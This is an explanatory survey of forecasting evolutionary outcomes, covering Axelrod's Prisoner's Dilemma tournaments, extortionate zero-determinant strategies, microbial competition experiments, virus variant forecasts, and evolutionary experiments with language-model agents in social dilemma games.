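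The distinction matters when forecasting a new market. An assistant that won its first market through talent should tend to win the next one too, but if it won through early luck, its record doesn't help predict the next result. Telling talent from luck requires an experiment, such as giving randomly chosen agents some early success and seeing whether they keep it.

### Restrictions that restore prediction

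With only two types, the state of a large mixed population is a point on a line. It cannot cycle, because it would have to pass through the same mix in both directions, and in continuous time the mix determines the direction. A strictly dominated type also vanishes under any rule that always moves agents towards the type with the higher payoff. The remaining difficulty is a tipping point, where predicting the outcome requires measuring the starting shares as well as the four payoffs.

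A constant advantage also removes the tipping point, however many types there are. Under replicator dynamics, the best type always gains on every other type, so there are no cycles and the starting shares affect only the timing. In a finite population, the best type can still die out by chance while it is rare, and the network affects how likely this is.

The network's effect is easier to calculate when selection is weak. The method of Allen and colleagues covers games, and *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation* (2019) gives a simple criterion for types with a constant advantage. Under death–birth updating, one can calculate an effective population size for any network with two-way links. The network raises a slightly better newcomer's chances of taking over if this size is larger than the actual number of agents, and lowers them if it is smaller.

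A population with strong payoff differences and many types can still be predictable if the types are playing a *potential game*. In these games, the types' payoffs are the slopes of a single function of their shares, called the potential. Hofbauer and Sandholm explain that any rule under which types with higher payoffs tend to grow moves the population uphill on this function, so it can't cycle. A forecaster can therefore know that the population will settle without knowing the exact rule.

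Services that slow down as they fill up are a common example. Suppose three services have capacities in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, and users care only about delay, which is proportional to load divided by capacity. The potential has a single peak, where the delays are equal and the services have 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the users. The population ends up there from any starting shares that give every service some users.

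If users instead gain from choosing what others choose, the potential has a peak for each service, at the point where everyone uses it. The population almost always ends at one of these peaks, but which one depends on where it starts and can also depend on the switching rule.

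## Computer tournaments: which behaviours win repeated games

Tournaments between computer programs are a simple way to test whether a few facts about an agent predict its success, because the programs never change, anyone can read them before they play, and an organiser can rerun the contest with other entrants. The political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of the two best-known tournaments in 1980. The programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier for Tit for Tat. Each program scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0.

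### Axelrod's two tournaments

Academics from five disciplines sent in 14 programs for the first tournament. Each program played 200 rounds against every other, against a copy of itself and against a program that moved at random. Two programs that always cooperated would score 600 each. Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, won with an average score of 504, although it can never outscore its opponent in a match, as *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015) points out.

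Eight of the entries were "nice", meaning they never defected first, except perhaps in the last few rounds. They took the top eight places with averages between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. Joss, one of the others, was a version of Tit for Tat that defected 10% of the time after its opponent cooperated. Joss beat Tit for Tat by 241 points to 236, but its unprovoked defections set off chains of retaliation, and after round 25 both programs defected for the rest of the match.

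Axelrod circulated these results and invited entries for a second tournament, in which the players did not know how long each match would last. He received 62 entries from six countries, and Tit for Tat won again. Fourteen of the top 15 programs were nice, meaning they were never the first to defect, compared with only one of the bottom 15. Axelrod concluded that a program should never defect first, should retaliate promptly but then forgive, should not try to outscore its opponent, and should be simple enough for others to understand.

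The best level of forgiveness depended on the other entrants. Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th. One of its new opponents, Tester, defected in every other round against programs that did not retaliate. Because these defections were never consecutive, Tit for Two Tats never retaliated.

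### When successful programs multiply

Axelrod also used the scores from the second tournament to simulate a population. All the programs started with equal shares, and each then multiplied in proportion to its average score, a rule known as the discrete replicator equation. After 1,000 generations Tit for Tat was the most common program and was still growing fastest, but it made up less than a fifth of the population. Nice programs all earn 3 points a round from each other, so once the others have died out, their scores barely differ.

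Harrington, the only program in the top 15 that was not nice, had come eighth. Its share grew for about 200 generations while it exploited weaker programs. Then those programs became rare, and by the 1,000th generation Harrington had almost disappeared. Extrapolating from its early growth would have given the wrong prediction.

### Predicting a score from a few opponents

Axelrod found that he could predict an entry's average score in the whole second tournament from its scores against five of the programs. His formula multiplies the entry's scores per round against those five by 0.202, 0.198, 0.110, 0.072 and 0.086 respectively, then adds the products and 0.795. A program that earned 3 points per round against all five would be predicted to average 2.80. The formula accounted for 98% of the variation in scores. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting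 Axelrod's second tournament*, got the entries' surviving code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. When they refitted the formula to their results, using the same five opponents, it accounted for 96% of the variation.

Five short trials take little effort to run, but Axelrod could choose the five opponents only after seeing how every program had done. A good score against a fixed set of opponents is also a poor guide to what happens once their shares of the population change. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) bred new programs by mutation and recombination, using eight representative entries as opponents. Most of the resulting programs resembled Tit for Tat, but in 11 of 40 runs the typical program did substantially better than Tit for Tat. These programs defected first, used the response to identify their opponent, and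 exploited one of the eight. Axelrod pointed out that they would undermine their own success in a changing population, because exploiting that opponent would make it rarer.

### Four numbers that describe an agent

A *memory-one* strategy depends only on the previous round. It is defined by its first move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the agent defected | After both defected |
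|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pavlov | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An extortioner | 11/13 | 1/2 | 7/26 | 0 |

Pavlov repeats its last move if it scored 3 or 5 points and changes it if it scored 0 or 1. Like any memory-one agent, it can be described by four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. An observer can estimate these by counting moves in past games, even if the agent is a language model whose internal workings nobody can interpret. When two memory-one agents play each other, their probabilities are usually enough to calculate both long-run scores without playing the game.

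Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against a memory-one opponent in an endlessly repeated game. Whatever the agent with the longer memory does, some memory-one strategy would produce the same scores. This result applies to one pair at a time, and in a tournament a longer memory can help a program work out which opponent it is facing.

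### How extortion works

Press and Dyson also discovered *zero-determinant* strategies, named after a determinant that becomes zero in their derivation. An agent using one can force a fixed linear relationship between its long-run score and its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. Some of these strategies hold the opponent's score at a chosen value between 1 and 3. Others are extortionate. The extortioner in the table above ensures that its score exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection, by three times as much as its opponent's score does.

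| Opponent cooperates | Extortioner's score per round | Opponent's score per round |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | 1 |
| half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| always | 3.73 | 1.91 |

To see why this works, let *m* be the fraction of rounds in which both cooperate, *s* the fraction in which only the opponent defects, and *t* the fraction in which only the extortioner defects. In a long game, the extortioner must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so

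(2/13)m + (1/2)s = (7/26)t, or 4m + 13s = 7t.

The extortioner's score exceeds 1 by 2m − s + 4t, and the opponent's exceeds 1 by 2m + 4s − t. The first amount minus three times the second is 7t − 4m − 13s, which is zero by the equation above.

An opponent that changes its behaviour to earn more therefore raises the extortioner's score by three times its own gain, and it earns most by always cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated a harsher extortioner, with a factor of five, against an opponent that improved its own score in small steps. In all ten runs, the opponent ended up always cooperating and earned 1.59 per round, while the extortioner earned 3.94.

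People sometimes give in to extortion as well. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired human subjects with computer players. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long and the subjects knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

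### Outscoring every opponent without spreading

An extortioner never scores less than its opponent, but it does badly against other extortioners. Two extortioners eventually both defect in the same round, and neither cooperates again after that, so each earns only 1 per round.

In a population of unconditional cooperators, a rare extortioner earns 3.73 while the cooperators earn 3, so extortioners spread. Once they are common, they mostly meet each other and earn 1, while a cooperator still earns 1.91 from them. By the formula for two types, extortioners stop spreading at 4/9 of the population. They do even worse against Tit for Tat, which keeps the two players' scores equal. Because an extortioner keeps its gain above 1 at three times its opponent's, the scores can be equal only if both players earn 1. Tit for Tat agents earn 3 from each other, so under replicator dynamics they take over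 from any starting share.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found the same pattern with a strategy that holds every opponent to a score of 2. It beats Pavlov by about 2.45 to 2. But two Pavlov agents earn 3 each when they play each other, while two agents using the other strategy earn only 2 each. Pavlov therefore earns more in any mixture of the two, and it drove the other strategy to extinction from every starting mix tested.

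The result changes if agents can recognise their own kind. Adami and Hintze considered a version of this strategy that cooperates with its own type and holds everyone else to a score of 2. Against Always Defect, the original version loses from any starting share, but the version with recognition takes over if it starts with more than 20% of the population. They expected such an advantage to be short-lived, because rivals could evolve to counter the recognition, for example by imitating the signal it relies on.

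Extortioners can also help cooperation get started. Among agents that always defect, an extortioner earns 1 like everyone else, so its type can become common by chance. Unconditional cooperators can then invade, since they earn 1.91 from extortioners, who earn only 1 from each other.

### Partners and rivals

Many of the best-known strategies are either *partners* or *rivals*. A rival, such as Always Defect or the extortioner, never scores less than its opponent. A partner cooperates fully with its own kind, and no opponent can earn more against it than by cooperating fully. An opponent may still outscore a partner, but only if both earn less than 3. No strategy can be both a partner and a rival when the expected number of rounds is finite, because a partner must never defect first and a rival must never cooperate first.

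Two probabilities are enough to tell whether an agent that responds only to its opponent's last move is a partner. With the payoffs used here and very long games, it is a partner if it always cooperates after the opponent cooperates and cooperates less than a third of the time after the opponent defects. If it cooperated after exactly a third of defections, an opponent that alternated between defecting and cooperating would earn 5 when it defected and an average of 1 when it cooperated. That averages 3 per round, the same as the opponent would earn by always cooperating.

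In simulations of evolution, partners do well when populations are large, mistakes are rare and cooperation brings large benefits. Rivals do well in small populations, where lowering the payoffs of the few other agents helps almost as much as raising one's own. They also have the advantage when games last only a few rounds.

### Which traits predict rank in thousands of tournaments

Axelrod drew his conclusions from two lists of entrants. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) used 195 strategies from an open-source library. In each of about 11,400 trials, between 3 and 195 randomly chosen strategies played four tournaments: a standard one, one where noise sometimes flipped a move, one where matches ended at random, and one with both noise and random endings. This gave about 45,600 tournaments, but the main results for noise and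 random endings use only those where the probabilities of a flipped move and of a match ending were at most 10%. There were about 1,150 of these with noise, 1,130 with random endings and 117 with both.

The table shows how strongly some of the traits correlated with finishing near the top. Positive numbers mean that strategies with more of the trait tended to finish higher.

| Trait | Standard | Noise | Random ending |
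|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after mutual cooperation | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cooperates after only the opponent defected | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.46 |
| Cooperates after mutual defection | −0.41 | −0.55 | −0.43 |
| Cooperates often overall | 0.32 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Behaves unlike a zero-determinant strategy | −0.47 | −0.59 | −0.46 |
| Makes random choices | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

Frequent cooperation was associated with success in standard tournaments and with failure in noisy ones. A statistical model that combined the main traits explained 54% of the variation in rank in standard tournaments and 37% in noisy ones. Axelrod's five opponents explained much more, but they were used only to predict scores in the tournament they came from.

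A forecaster could have measured only some of these traits in advance. Glynatsi and colleagues recorded the cooperation rates during the tournaments, so those rates partly depend on the opponents each strategy met. Tit for Tat, for example, cooperates about as often as its opponent. This matching may also explain its early success, because in most kinds of tournament the winner tended to cooperate about as often as the average entrant.

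Glynatsi and colleagues revised Axelrod's advice accordingly.

| Axelrod | Glynatsi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Never defect first | Good advice without noise or in longer games |
| Retaliate, then forgive | Retaliate more readily in short matches and be more generous under noise |
| Don't try to outscore the opponent | Be a little envious |
| Don't be too clever | Clever strategies can do well |
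| | Match the average level of cooperation |

Successful strategies behaved somewhat like extortioners, but zero-determinant strategies rarely did well. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that the winners exploited weak opponents and cooperated with strong ones, whereas extortioners pressured every opponent.

No strategy did well in every setting. DBS, a strategy designed for noise, won at least half of the noisy tournaments it entered, but it was not among the top 15 when matches ended at random. A program trained for noisy play came closest to doing well everywhere, ranking in the top four in all four kinds of tournament. Ten of the top 15 strategies in standard tournaments were also trained programs. Their developers had trained them against many of the strategies they met here, so the programs might have done worse against less familiar opponents.

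### The same programs against other entrants

Tit for Tat's second victory was partly luck, because some of the programs made random choices. When Knight and colleagues repeated the tournament 25,000 times with the same entries, Tit for Tat won about 63% of the time. A more elaborate variant of it, written by Otto Borufsen, won 31%.

The other entries also suited Tit for Tat. Entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. On average, the programs cooperated in 75% of rounds. Knight and colleagues then added every possible combination of one to four strategies from a set of 209 others. Tit for Tat still won in 61% to 85% of the combinations, depending on the number added. But when they added all 209, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came only 16th. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies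 for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) ran a tournament with 176 strategies 50,000 times, and Tit for Tat never won.

Noise hurts Tit for Tat because a single mistake makes two copies take turns defecting, and a second mistake can leave them both defecting. In a long enough game, each of the four outcomes occurs in a quarter of the rounds, however rare the mistakes are, and the two copies average 2.25 points per round instead of 3. Generous Tit for Tat returns to cooperation about three rounds after a single mistake. When Knight and colleagues added 1% noise to the second tournament, Borufsen's program fell to tenth but still beat Tit for Tat, while several programs from the middle of the rankings rose to the top.

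Match length also affects how well a program does. A program that cooperates until its opponent first defects, then defects in every later round, came last among the eight nice entries in Axelrod's first tournament. In the study by Glynatsi and colleagues, the same rule was among the top 15 when matches ended at random, because a shorter match leaves fewer rounds for permanent defection to lower its score.

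People chose the entrants in all these tournaments, and a library of strategies can include ones nobody would use. In a population, success determines which opponents are common, so the value of a trait can change within a single run. Axelrod saw this in ten further runs of his breeding experiment, where the evolving programs played each other instead of the eight representatives. At first, few programs responded to cooperation, so those that defected did best and cooperation declined. After 10 to 20 generations, programs that returned cooperation began to do well with each other, and cooperation spread.

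## Microbes and viruses: forecasts tested against real populations

Unlike the programs in a tournament, bacteria and viruses evolve, change their surroundings and compete with whatever rivals are present. Biologists have used small-scale measurements to forecast what would happen in these populations, then let them develop and counted how often the forecasts were wrong.

The error rates depend on how bacteria feed and how viruses spread, so they do not apply to AI agents, even where the same equations describe the agents.

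### From pairs of bacteria to larger mixtures

In *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017) grew eight species of soil bacteria in pairs, in all 56 possible trios, and in groups of seven and eight. Every 48 hours they diluted each culture 1,500-fold into fresh medium. After five cycles of growth and dilution, they spread samples on plates and counted the colonies, which look different for each species.

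Friedman and colleagues predicted which species would survive in larger groups from the outcomes of pairs. Their simple rule was that species survive together if they all coexist with each other in pairs, and a species dies out if any of the survivors excludes it in a pair. For example, if A coexists with both B and C, but B drives out C when the two are alone, a mixture of all three should end up as A and B.

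In the trios, this predicted survival with an accuracy of about 90%. By the outcomes that Friedman and colleagues list, 72% of the species survived in the 53 trios that had a single reproducible result, so always predicting survival would have been right that often in those trios.

Pair results alone were less accurate for groups of seven or eight species. Friedman and colleagues regained an accuracy of about 90% only by adding trio results, which can reveal, for example, that a species able to live with A or with B cannot live with both. Eight species make 28 pairs and 56 trios, so testing them all is a lot of work to forecast one mixture. It makes more sense for choosing among many mixtures, since eight species can form 219 groups of three or more.

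The other three trios failed in different ways. One had a tipping point, and the other two gave different results even when repeated from the same start. Those two trios shared a pair of species, so Friedman and colleagues tested that pair again with eight separately grown batches and six starting mixes. The two species always coexisted, but their proportions varied, mainly from batch to batch, probably because the bacteria had evolved while growing before the contest.

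Measurements on single species were much less useful. Fast growers survived more often than slow ones, but even when one species grew much faster than the other, the slower one was about as likely to coexist with it as to die out. A standard model of competition, fitted to the growth of single species and pairs over time, predicted survival no better than the simple rule.

Other experiments had similar results. *Interspecies bacterial competition regulates community assembly in the C. elegans intestine* fed bacteria to small worms and found that pair results predicted the trios in their guts, while single-species results did not. The rule did somewhat worse in *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion*, where pair results were inconsistent with 8 of 36 three-species cultures. In all eight, yeast survived although the rule predicted it would die out.

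### Species that survive together but not in pairs

Chang, Bajić and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities*, started with 12 stable communities and grew pairs of species from the same community under identical conditions. In hundreds of these contests, the most common result was that one species drove out the other. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026), in *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, report that in experiments of this kind as many as 60–70% of the pairs in a stable community cannot coexist without the other species.

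The 60–70% can't be compared with Friedman's 10% error rate, because the two experiments chose species differently. Friedman and colleagues mixed species and watched some of them die out, so correct predictions of extinction could count in their rule's favour. Chang and colleagues tested only species that had survived together, so every exclusion in a pair counts against the rule. Their result still shows that a species can lose to another in a pair and yet survive alongside it in a larger community.

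Chang and colleagues found a hierarchy rather than the rock-paper-scissors cycles that could explain such coexistence. If A excluded B and B excluded C, A nearly always excluded C too.

Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi show that indirect effects are enough. In their model, a species on its own grows to an abundance of 1, and each competitor holds it below that level in proportion to the competitor's own abundance. Suppose B's effect on C has a strength of 1.2. When B is at 1, a rare C has a growth rate of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so it dies out. Now add A, which affects B with a strength of 0.6 and C with a strength of 0.1, and suppose that the other effects are negligible. A stays at 1 and holds B down to 0.4. C's growth rate when rare becomes

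1 − (1.2 × 0.4) − 0.1 = 0.42,

so C survives. A harms C directly, but helps it more by suppressing its worst competitor. All the pair results here are the same as in the earlier example, where the rule predicted that C would die out.

With three species, one can trace these effects by hand. In larger communities, they run through chains of four to six species, and if competition is strong, the long chains matter as much as the short ones. Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi found that a competitor's direct effect on a species is then a poor predictor of its overall effect on that species. In random models, up to about 60% of the pairs in a community of ten species could be pairs that exclude each other.

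Measuring every interaction might not solve the problem, because the calculation amplifies small errors. With errors of about 10% in the measured interactions, only about half of the sets of species predicted to coexist did so in a moderately sensitive community, and 15% did in a more sensitive one.

Pair contests can even fail to identify the strongest competitor. In *Growth tradeoffs produce complex microbial communities on a single limiting resource*, Manhart and Shakhnovich (2018) modelled strains that differ only in traits such as how fast they grow and how long they take to start growing. In their model, a strain that wins every pair contest can still go extinct when all the strains compete together.

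That is a theoretical possibility, but real communities seem to be easier to predict. Álvaro Sánchez, who worked with Chang, says in CNB-CSIC's *microbial communities are more than the sum of their parts* that the most abundant species also tended to be the most competitive in pairs. *Transitive interactions among rhizobia determine their symbiotic fitness* found that, for bacteria that live in plant roots, the pairwise ranking also held in groups of six and eight strains. Pair contests may therefore be better at predicting which type will lead than which types will die out.

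### The species that needs least

The ecologist David Tilman proposed a way to forecast which species will win a competition for a resource by measuring each species alone. A species grown by itself on a limited supply of a resource, such as nitrogen, uses up the resource until new growth only just makes up for deaths. The amount of the resource left at that point is the species' R*, and the species with the lowest R* should win.

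Suppose a species with an R* of 0.20 arrives where a resident species has brought the resource down to its own R* of 0.33. The newcomer can grow at that level, and as it does, it lowers the resource further. The resident's population shrinks once the resource falls below 0.33, and is still shrinking when the resource reaches 0.20 and the newcomer's population levels off.

A common model sets a species' growth rate at

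maximum rate × R ÷ (R + K) − loss rate,

where R is the amount of the resource and K is the amount at which the species grows at half its maximum rate before losses. At R* the growth rate is zero, which gives

R* = K × loss rate ÷ (maximum rate − loss rate).

The table compares two imaginary species, one fast and one frugal.

| | Maximum rate per day | K | R* with a loss rate of 0.25 | R* with a loss rate of 0.40 |
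|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Frugal | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The frugal species wins when losses are low, but the fast one wins when they are high. An R* is therefore useful only under the conditions in which it was measured. *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* found the same kind of reversal in bacteria. Slow growers beat fast ones under light dilution, but heavier dilution favoured the fast growers.

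R* has predicted well where its assumptions hold. *A Mechanistic Study of Plant and Microbial Controls over R\* for Nitrogen* lists successful predictions for California grasslands, alpine meadows and Midwestern prairies. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* reports that about 75% of the tests in one meta-analysis supported the theory, and that 23 of 25 phytoplankton studies supported it strongly. However, *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* points out that most of this evidence comes from a few grassland and phytoplankton systems.

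The theory assumes that all the species need the same scarce resource and do not otherwise interfere with each other. Friedman's bacteria violated the second assumption. Some grew worse in medium that another species had already used, even after the researchers added fresh nutrients, and several grew denser with a partner than alone. This may be one reason their growth in isolation predicted so little.

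With several scarce resources, several species can coexist if each has the lowest R* for a different one, and if their consumption and the environment's supply meet some further conditions. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* describes a case where the second resource, light, was easy to miss. Cultures of two kinds of microscopic algae, *Cyanobium* and *Nannochloropsis*, started with very different shares but all settled at the same mix, because the two species used different colours of light. They had almost the same R* for phosphorus, so competition for phosphorus alone should have let their shares drift at random.

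The forecast can also fail when the nutrient supply fluctuates. In the table, the fast species gains after each burst of nutrients and the frugal one gains when nutrients run low. If the supply keeps alternating between these conditions, knowing which species has the lower R* is not enough to predict which will win, or whether both will last.

### Forecasting the shares of virus variants

New variants of the COVID-19 virus repeatedly replaced older ones, and laboratories recorded the replacements by sequencing patient samples. These records provide a test of the theory's simplest forecast, which assumes that each type has a constant growth advantage.

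With a constant advantage, the logarithm of the ratio of two variants' shares follows a straight line, which a forecaster can fit to recent samples and extend. With many variants, the predicted share of each one is

e^(starting level + growth rate × time) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all variants.

With only two variants, this gives the S-shaped logistic curve.

Suppose a variant makes up 20 of 1,000 samples on one day and 50 of 1,000 ten days later. The ratio of the variant to all other samples has grown by a factor of about 2.6, or 0.095 per day on a logarithmic scale. If it keeps growing at that rate for another 30 days, the variant's share will reach 47%. But the counts of 20 and 50 are subject to chance, and this alone makes any share from about 14% to 84% plausible. With ten times as many samples, the range narrows to between 34% and 61%.

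Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, measured how well such forecasts would have done in eight countries during 2022. For the 1st and 15th of each month, they reconstructed the data available at the time, fitted the model and compared its estimates with the shares calculated from later data. Because sequences arrive late, the model had to estimate current shares as well as future ones. The baseline was a no-change forecast, which repeated the average shares from the last seven days with data.

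The table gives the average error in percentage points for a country with a great deal of sequencing and one with very little.

| Estimated shares | US, fitted curve | US, no change | Vietnam, fitted curve | Vietnam, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days earlier | 0.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 21.0 |
| Same day | 2.3 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 25.6 |
| 30 days later | 6.3 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 33.2 |

Most forecasts had much smaller errors than these averages. The median error for the US was 0.7 points at 30 days, but a minority of forecasts missed badly. Each error is an average over all the variants, which can hide a large miss on the one that matters. If a forecast for seven variants is 20 points too low for one, 20 points too high for another and right for the rest, its average error is under 6 points.

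The worst forecasts tended to involve new variants. Abousamra and colleagues found that the estimated advantage of a new variant often changed sharply during its first one to three weeks and then steadied. Forecasts are therefore least reliable in those early weeks, when a warning would be most useful.

About 200 sequences a week removed most of the avoidable error, and more than 1,000 a week improved the forecasts little further. Combining data from several countries helped where samples were scarce. More complicated models, including one that let each variant's advantage drift over time, did about as well as the simple curve.

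The models' forecast ranges were also too narrow. In the countries with the most sequencing, ranges meant to contain 95% of later results contained fewer than half. Abousamra and colleagues suspect that samples varied more than the models allowed for and that the variants' advantages changed as they evolved.

### Reading success from a family tree

Fitting a growth curve requires samples from several dates. In *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees*, Neher, Russell and Shraiman (2014) needed only one set of virus sequences, which they used to reconstruct a family tree. A virus that spreads well leaves many descendants, so its part of the tree should have many recent branches.

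Their *local branching index* measures this by adding up the lengths of all the branches around a point in the tree, with less weight for those further away. The weight falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, over a chosen distance. If a very long branch without splits adds 1 to the index, one that splits in two after a tenth of the chosen distance adds about 1.9, and one that splits after twice the distance adds about 1.14. A high index indicates dense branching nearby.

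Neher and colleagues tested the index on H3N2 influenza from 1995 to 2013. For each year, they took sequences collected up to February and picked the one with the highest index as the likely closest relative of the following winter's viruses. The pick was better than a random one in 16 of the 19 years and close to the best possible in about 30% of cases. On average, the index did as well as a specialised influenza model trained on earlier years, and much better than a method that extended the recent growth of each branch of the tree.

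Many of the weaker predictions came in years when one large mutation changed how the immune system recognised the virus. The method assumes that fitness changes through many small steps, so that the most successful viruses now are likely to be the ancestors of later successful ones, but a single large mutation can make an ordinary virus dominant.

Neher later helped re-examine the index with much more data. In *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (2021), Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues followed individual mutations in H3N2 and found that those with a high index were no more likely to take over than those with a low one. Viruses picked using the index still resembled the next season's, but so did the *consensus sequence*, which has the most common building block at each position. The index apparently worked because it favoured typical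 viruses, which are usually closer to the future population than a random virus is.

Early growth was a poor guide too. Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues looked at 120 new mutations that had reached a share of about 30%. On average, their share then stopped rising, and after two months it was about as likely to have fallen as to have risen. A mutation's chance of eventually taking over was close to its current share, as it would be if no mutation had an advantage. In H1N1, another influenza virus, the share of new mutations did tend to keep rising.

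These results don't contradict the COVID-19 forecasts, because they concern single mutations rather than whole variants. But they show that a type's past rise can be a poor reason to expect it to keep rising. Many mutations that reach a frequency of 30% got there by luck or by sharing a virus with a more useful mutation.

### Time, changing conditions and new arrivals

For bacteria, generations are a better measure of a forecast's horizon than days. Friedman's five cycles lasted only about 53 generations, since a population must double 10 to 11 times to recover from a 1,500-fold dilution. Meroz, Tovi and colleagues (2021), in *Community composition of microbial microcosms follows simple assembly rules at evolutionary timescales*, followed 87 communities of two or three species for about 400 generations. Most of the communities changed in composition as the bacteria evolved, but the changes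 were similar in repeated runs, and the changes in trios matched those in pairs. Pair experiments could therefore still help with a longer forecast if they ran for as long as the forecast period.

A type can also change its own conditions by spreading. A COVID-19 variant spreads partly because people who are immune to its rivals are not immune to it, and each infection reduces that advantage. *SARS-CoV-2 evolution on a dynamic immune landscape* estimated how many people were still susceptible to each variant, compared with the average for all variants circulating at the time. Its model, which let the advantage change over time, matched the turning points of several successive variants in 2022 and 2023. Assuming a constant advantage is a reasonable approximation for a month, but over longer periods it would predict that every leading variant goes on to dominate.

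None of the variant models that Abousamra and colleagues tested could include a variant that did not yet exist. Better estimates for the current variants would not remove this limit.

Whether a newcomer succeeds also depends on how far the residents have evolved. In *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion*, researchers added other bacteria to a culture of yeast and *E. coli*. The original pair coexisted with 5 of 11 newcomers. With *E. coli* that had evolved for 4,000 generations, the pair excluded 11 of 12.

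## Experiments with language models in evolving populations

Since 2024, researchers have run evolution experiments on language models. The models play a *social dilemma*, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. The models either choose each move as they play or write a program that plays for them. The researchers then replace some of the less successful players with copies of the more successful ones, and the next generation plays.

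The models supply only the behaviour. The researchers decide who can copy whom, how strongly payoffs affect copying and how many generations to run.

### Strategies passed on as advice

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) introduced this generational design with a donor game. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In every round they meet in pairs, and one agent, the donor, gives up as much as it likes, while the recipient gets twice that amount. The donor can see how much the recipient gave its previous partner, and how that partner had behaved before. No two agents meet twice, so giving benefits the donor only if third parties reward it.

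After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of their five runs. Populations of GPT-4o became slightly less cooperative in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash populations showed no reliable trend.

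The first generation's behaviour seemed to predict how the Claude runs would end. Agents initially gave away an average of 44% and 47% of their resources in the two runs that failed, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation can't develop if initial generosity is below some threshold. But they noticed the pattern after the runs, and with only five runs, there would be a one in ten chance of the two failures having the lowest initial giving even if it were unrelated to the outcome.

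It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. The model had just written half of the strategies in each generation. If Claude tends to make strategies more generous when revising them, donations would rise even if survivors were picked at random. Vallinder and Hughes saw signs of this. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem in a market setting by adding a control without selection.

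### Three models competing for 512 users

Each of these populations contained only one model, so the results do not show which model would displace another. In their simulation of 512 users, Willis and colleagues put Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini into the same population. Each model came with either a Collective instruction, to put the group first, or a Selfish one, to put its own user first.

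The models wrote programs for three games:

- In the *public goods game*, each player keeps one unit or pays it into a pot. The pot doubles, and all players get an equal share of it.
- In the *collective risk game*, each player again keeps or pays one unit. Everyone receives two units if at least half the group pays, and nothing otherwise.
- In the *common pool game*, each player takes a single or a double portion of a shared stock. If everyone takes a single portion, half the stock remains and grows back in full. If everyone takes a double portion, the stock is gone for good.

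Each model wrote 512 programs for each game and instruction, for a total of 9,216. The models described each strategy in words before turning it into code. Willis and colleagues also varied the wording of the instructions, using words such as "altruistic" or "benevolent", so that no single word would determine the results.

The programs played 20-round games in groups of 4 or 64. A user who copied another user adopted that user's model and instruction but received a random program of that type. In each generation, about one user in 200 also changed model or instruction at random. The table shows shares averaged over the last 100 of the 2,000 generations, in 100 runs for each game and group size. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff possible in the game and 100% at the highest.

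| | Public goods, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Collective risk, 4 | Collective risk, 64 | Common pool, 4 | Common pool, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Selfish | 24% | 8% | 31% | 5% | 1% | 38% |
| Gemini, Selfish | 27% | 16% | 13% | 6% | 41% | 14% |
| GPT, Selfish | 9% | 65% | 38% | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| All Collective types | 40% | 11% | 18% | 9% | 56% | 19% |
| Welfare | 65% | 4% | 57% | 23% | 91% | 15% |

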